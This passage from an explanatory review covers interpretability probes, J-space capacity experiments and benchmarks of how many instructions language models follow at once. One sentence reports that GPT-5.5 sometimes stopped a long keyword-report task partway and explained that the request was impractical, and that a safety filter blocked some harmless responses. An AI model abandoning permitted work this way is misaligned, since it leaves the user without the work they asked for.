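where x_i and x_j are the reduced activations. A separate probe found one direction for a point's depth in the diagram. With five dimensions for distance and one for depth, the result is a fixed subspace of six dimensions, which is low-dimensional in the strict, linear sense.

In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, deleting this subspace lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the six directions along which activations varied most over the whole chain of thought. Deleting the six main directions of the activations for the points lowered it slightly more. The subspace matters for the task, but the comparison doesn't show that it matters because it represents distance and depth.

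For GSM8K, the researchers had another language model judge which earlier steps each step depended on, and averaged the activations over each step. The probes worked much less well here. In the reasoning model, the correlation between predicted and actual values was at best 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. The researchers then deleted the subspaces while the models solved the problems again, and counted failures among the problems each model had originally solved:

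| Deleted subspace | Reasoning model, loss in points | Chat model, loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random, of equal rank | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The reasoning model had solved 91% of 400 problems, so 5.49 points is about 20 problems and 2.75 points about 10. Deleting both depth and distance lowered its accuracy less than deleting distance alone, which suggests that differences of a few problems are partly due to chance. The effect in the chat model, which also has 14 billion parameters, is much too large to be explained by chance. Dawes and colleagues attribute it to a more fragile computation in that model, not to a better representation of structure.

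The random control for both results has the same weakness as the one in the J-space ablations. The probes' subspace lies within the ten directions of greatest variance, so deleting it removes more of an activation than deleting a random subspace.

Another test used questions about the common ancestor of two points in a branching diagram. After the deletion, the reasoning model solved 52% of the questions it had originally got right, compared with 73% after a random deletion. But it also solved more of those it had got wrong, and its overall accuracy stayed at 40.2%. Dawes and colleagues call their causal results outside the original task exploratory. They also found that the probes kept improving beyond ten PCA dimensions, so the six-dimensional subspace holds only part of the model's information about the structure.

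## How many words, tasks and instructions fit at once

Even when a model writes out its steps, each forward pass has to hold whatever the next word depends on, so a small capacity per pass could still limit the model. The count of about 25 active J-lens vectors doesn't give the number of separate ideas, so Gurnee and colleagues also measured capacity in words and in tasks. Other researchers have counted how many instructions a model follows in a single response. Both kinds of experiment find limits, but these may have different causes.

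### Lists of related and unrelated words

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and read the J-lens at each comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in at least one workspace layer.

When the words in the list were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at any comma. The number stayed flat as the list went on because only the most recent few words remained. At the layer 79% of the way through the network, only one or two were present. The total of six therefore comes from different layers holding different words.

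By contrast, when all the words in a list came from a single category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present in the readout within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

The model has probably stored the category, since it can't have stored words it hasn't read. The J-lens vectors for all the category's members overlap with that representation. Suppose the vector for "shark" is (1, 1, 0) and the vector for "whale" is (1, 0, 1), where the first coordinate stands for being an animal and the other two distinguish the species. An activation of (3, 0, 0) contains only the category, but both words get a score of 3. If the model had also stored "shark", the second coordinate would be positive and "shark" would score higher than "whale".

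The researchers then changed the category partway through. After eight animals, a single colour word filled the readout with colour words and removed most of the animals. In lists made of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed throughout, and disappeared within a few words of the start of the next block. Animals read early in a block stayed in the readout until the block ended, so topic changes, rather than the passage of tokens, clear the J-space. This may also explain the results for lists of unrelated words, where almost every word changes the topic.

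A word's category alone would keep it in the readout throughout its block, so its staying there isn't good evidence that the model has stored that specific word. The model can also still use a word that has disappeared from the readout, because attention can still retrieve it from the text.

Dehaene and Naccache compare these results with human working memory, which they put at three or four items. They think 25 is an overestimate, because many of the vectors describe aspects of the same object or scene. In their interpretation, the J-space holds one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total, and its contents may be best understood as a single "state of mind" or context.

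The count of six also depends on the method. Gurnee and colleagues got the same overall pattern with cut-offs other than the top 25, but Mazaheri found in Qwen that a concept's rank is only loosely related to how much of it an activation contains. The lists support low dimensionality only in the sparse sense, meaning that few separate ideas are active at once.

### Two silent tasks

If the J-space is a bottleneck, two tasks that need it should interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by extending their experiment on control on request, in which the model copies a sentence while concentrating on something else. This time the prompt gave it two things to concentrate on, either two concepts (citrus fruits and farm animals) or a concept and a calculation (citrus fruits and 3² − 2).

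With two concepts, words for both appeared at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", and neither appeared at "on". With a concept and a calculation, citrus words appeared at "ook" and the answer, seven, appeared at "on". To check whether this held generally, the researchers measured how often the other task's content reached the J-lens's top ten at tokens where one task's content did. They compared this with how often it did so in prompts that gave each task alone.

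| Silent tasks | Second task also present | Expected from separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts share tokens about as often as they would if they were independent, but a concept and a computed answer share tokens less than a third as often as they would if they were independent.

The overall loss was smaller, because the model could put the two tasks at different tokens. Most content still reached the top five somewhere in the response about as often as with only one task. The computed answer dropped most, from 95% of trials to 72%. The model never wrote this answer, so these figures measure how often it became readable, not how often the model calculated correctly. If the drop applied equally at every token, it would lower the expected overlap from 0.29 to about 0.22, so it can't by itself explain an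 overlap of 0.09.

In people, attending to one stimulus can delay the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed looking for similar interference in Claude, and they describe the effect that Gurnee and colleagues found as moderate. It isn't clear that calculating causes the effect, since the second task also replaced a concept with a number. Asking the model to keep "seven" in mind without calculating would distinguish between the two explanations.

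### Hundreds of keywords in one report

Instruction benchmarks measure a much larger quantity. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. They took the words from companies' annual filings and counted only exact matches. Each model wrote five reports at each list length. These are some of the results, as the share of required words included:

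| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98% | 85% | 69% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 98% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 95% | 74% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 94% | 77% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 49% | 22% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98% | 43% | 17% | 9% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then fell off. GPT-4.1 declined roughly in a straight line. Claude 3.5 Haiku and others dropped steeply at first and then levelled out, a pattern the researchers call exponential.

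Haiku included between 39 and 43 of the required words whether the list had 50, 100, 250 or 500, so its percentage fell mainly because the list grew. It also took between 9 and 12 seconds to write each report, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time rose from 17 seconds to 72 as the list grew. Haiku may have written a report of its usual length each time and included as many of the words as fit. Some of the words would probably have appeared in any business report without an instruction. A low score on a long list is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten most of the list.

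Position in the list mattered most at intermediate lengths. The error rate in the last third of the list, divided by the rate in the first third, was low for short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 words, and mostly returned to between 1.0 and 1.5 above 300. In GPT-4.1 mini, for example, this ratio was 3.4 at 100 words and 1.6 at 500. As lists get longer, models first miss words mainly near the end, then throughout the list.

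Newer models have raised this limit considerably. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Three of the original models scored close to their earlier results. The leading models of May 2026 scored 100% on 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000 words, though it did worse at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000.

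Many of the remaining failures weren't omissions. On very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and politely explained that the request was impractical. A safety filter blocked some of Claude's responses because of combinations of words in the list.

### Obeying every instruction at once

A model can obey most of its instructions and still almost never obey all of them. If it obeys each of 50 instructions 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it obeys all 50 with probability

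0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The share of perfect responses depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. At 98%, the model makes one error per response on average, but the share of perfect responses could be as high as 98% if all the errors fell in the same few responses, or zero if every response contained exactly one error.

Researchers sometimes call the resulting collapse the "curse of instructions". In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave ten models writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas, and used a program to check whether the models followed each one. To test whether multiplication alone explains the collapse, they predicted how often a model would obey all ten instructions by multiplying its success rates on the individual instructions. When they measured those rates one instruction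 at a time, the predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they measured the rates with the other nine instructions also present, the error was 2 points.

As instructions accumulate, a model becomes less likely to obey each one, and its chance of obeying all of them is close to what it would be if the failures were independent. In a similar test on code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines below a maximum length 97% of the time when that was its only instruction, but 2% of the time when it had five others. Those six were all the style rules available, and one required a licence notice. The drop could therefore have come from a single awkward combination, such as long lines in the notice, rather than from the number of rules.

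Compounding also explains why different measures of the same ability can seem to conflict. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on prompts with 10 to 160 rules. No model produced a perfect response with 80 rules or more, whatever the format of the prompt. Even a model that obeyed each of 80 rules 94% of the time would produce a perfect response only about once in 140 attempts.

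Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. These included avoiding a letter, writing a set number of paragraphs and making each sentence longer than the last. Averaged over the models, the success rate on an individual constraint when there were k of them was close to

72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

The formula fitted to results for up to eight constraints predicted the results for nine to twelve almost exactly. With eight constraints, models satisfied each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The chance of satisfying every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the best model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

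Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, although the averages don't multiply as independence might suggest. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below 5.7%. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over models of very different ability. If one model satisfied each constraint 80% of the time and another never satisfied any, their average would be 40%, but 8.4% of their responses would satisfy all eight constraints. The better evidence for near-independence is that the outcomes for pairs of constraints within each model had an average correlation of only 0.067, where 0 means no relationship.

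### The kind of instruction matters more than the number

Four models appear in both the keyword test and Vasileva's benchmark, and their results show how little a single figure for capacity means:

| Model | Required words included, according to Arize | Mixed constraints at which fewer than half of responses satisfy all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of 5,000 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of 5,000 | 6 |
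| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly all, up to 5,000 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Slightly over half of 2,000 | 3 |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since the first column gives credit for each word and the second requires everything. But including a word is also unusually easy to combine with other instructions. The model only has to do it once, anywhere in the text, and later words can't undo it. In Vasileva's results, models included required words 98% of the time when they had no other constraint and 80% of the time on average over all prompts. They wrote the required number of paragraphs 100% and 40% of the time, respectively. Compliance fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure as for constraints on vocabulary, and it fell fastest for constraints that required the model to keep track of something throughout the response.

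Instructions can also interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to 20 instructions chosen at random from a pool of 22. The share that models obeyed fell from 96% with a single instruction to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. In one response, GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to write in JSON, a strict data format, which made it impossible to obey four of the other seven instructions, such as those asking for headings and all-lowercase text.

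The researchers left such contradictions in because real prompts contain them. With 20 of the 22 instructions in use, about 82% of random combinations include both a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. No model could score 100% on these, so the fall in scores overstates the effect of the number of instructions alone. Anand and Chattaraj also found that about 12% of the compatible pairs failed together more often than their separate success rates predict, although the confidence interval, 4.6 to 11.6%, suggests a slightly lower figure. Vasileva excluded incompatible combinations and found almost no pairs that interfered, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

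*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) used rules that replace one word with another in a meaningless text, in order to remove differences between instructions. Every rule has the same form, no rule affects another, and a program can determine the correct word at each place. GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. This number halved to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing, so the load depended on how often the rules were applied as well as how many there were.

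*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) extends this approach to seven models and distinguishes losing one's place in the text from applying a rule wrongly. Adding rules made some models slightly better at keeping their place and others slightly worse, but in practice the number of rules never limited this ability. Errors in applying rules therefore need a separate explanation.

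Evidence on whether the order of instructions matters is mixed. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 constraints and found that position made almost no difference. Kutomanov cites two studies that did find an effect. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 favoured required words early in a list, while Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. In Zeng and colleagues' study, models did best when the hardest constraints came first.

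### Whether the internal limit explains the failures

Vasileva points out that a ceiling of five or six constraints resembles estimates of human working memory, but doesn't claim that the two share a mechanism. There is little reason to accept the same comparison for the six unrelated words in Claude's J-space. The ceiling for constraints depends on the 50% threshold chosen, ranges from one to seven across models, and rises into the thousands when the instructions are keywords.

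A model may be able to follow more instructions than it can hold at once, because the instructions stay in the prompt. When a report turns to sales, attention can retrieve "revenue" from a list in the prompt, and a few sentences later it can retrieve "logistics". The model only has to hold what matters for the next word or two. Some instructions may not need the J-space. For instance, Claude can break lines at a fixed width without any sign of the character count in the J-lens.

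The internal limit is more likely to matter when several instructions apply to the same word. A model might have to avoid the letter "e", keep every word below nine letters, count its sentences and make each one longer than the last. Rereading the prompt doesn't help much because all four requirements apply at once and two of them depend on running totals. This fits Vasileva's finding that such tracking declines most under load, and the two-task experiment, in which a calculation rarely shared a token with anything else. But counting could also decline for reasons unrelated to the J-space.

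Some behavioural evidence counts against the idea that a model holds instructions in a fixed number of places. Suppose a model could keep exactly five of ten instructions, chosen at random. Keeping one would leave less room for the others, so the correlation between any two would be −1/9, or about −0.11. Vasileva found a negative correlation for only one pair of constraints, and the average correlation across pairs was slightly positive. Differences in difficulty between prompts could hide a weak trade-off, because they make all the constraints in a prompt succeed or fail together. Still, the results look more like the model following every instruction less reliably than like some instructions displacing others.

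Attention could produce that pattern. An attention head's weights on earlier tokens always add up to one, so when more tokens are relevant, each can get less weight. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which Gong and Zhang trained small transformers to detect whether each item in a sequence matched the one n places earlier. As n grew, attention became more spread out, which Gong and Zhang linked to the models' limited memory.

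Repeating instructions also helps, which suggests that retrieval is part of the problem. In a benchmark of long conversations about images, repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points. Repetition makes requirements easier to find without reducing their number or the effort of meeting them. Anand and Chattaraj got a smaller benefit by having a model reorganise the instructions into a checklist with notes on conflicts. GPT-5-mini's compliance rose by 11 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve.

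Output length also limits how many constraints a model can meet, independently of memory. When Vasileva allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro longer outputs, the number of constraints at which it failed more than half the time rose from three to five. Prompting models to plan first had no consistent additional effect.

None of these benchmarks measured what was in the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't test more than two silent tasks at once. Harada and colleagues say they can't explain the decline they measured, and suggest studying attention and activations. The evidence linking the internal limits to the behavioural ones is therefore indirect.

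Kutomanov's word-replacement task would suit a direct test, because the experimenter knows where each rule applies. The replacement would have to involve a hidden step, such as writing the capital of the country the rule names. Otherwise the J-lens would show the replacement simply because the model was about to write it. Researchers could then increase the number of rules and check whether the country is missing from the J-space where the model makes mistakes.

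A missing country could be a symptom of some earlier failure, so the test would also need an intervention. If adding the country's J-lens vector corrected the mistakes, and adding another country's vector produced that country's capital, the missing country would be the cause of the mistakes. A second comparison could keep the number of instructions at 20 and vary only how many apply to the same word. If the J-space is the bottleneck, the model should have few problems with 20 instructions that each apply to a different paragraph, but many with 20 that all apply to every sentence.
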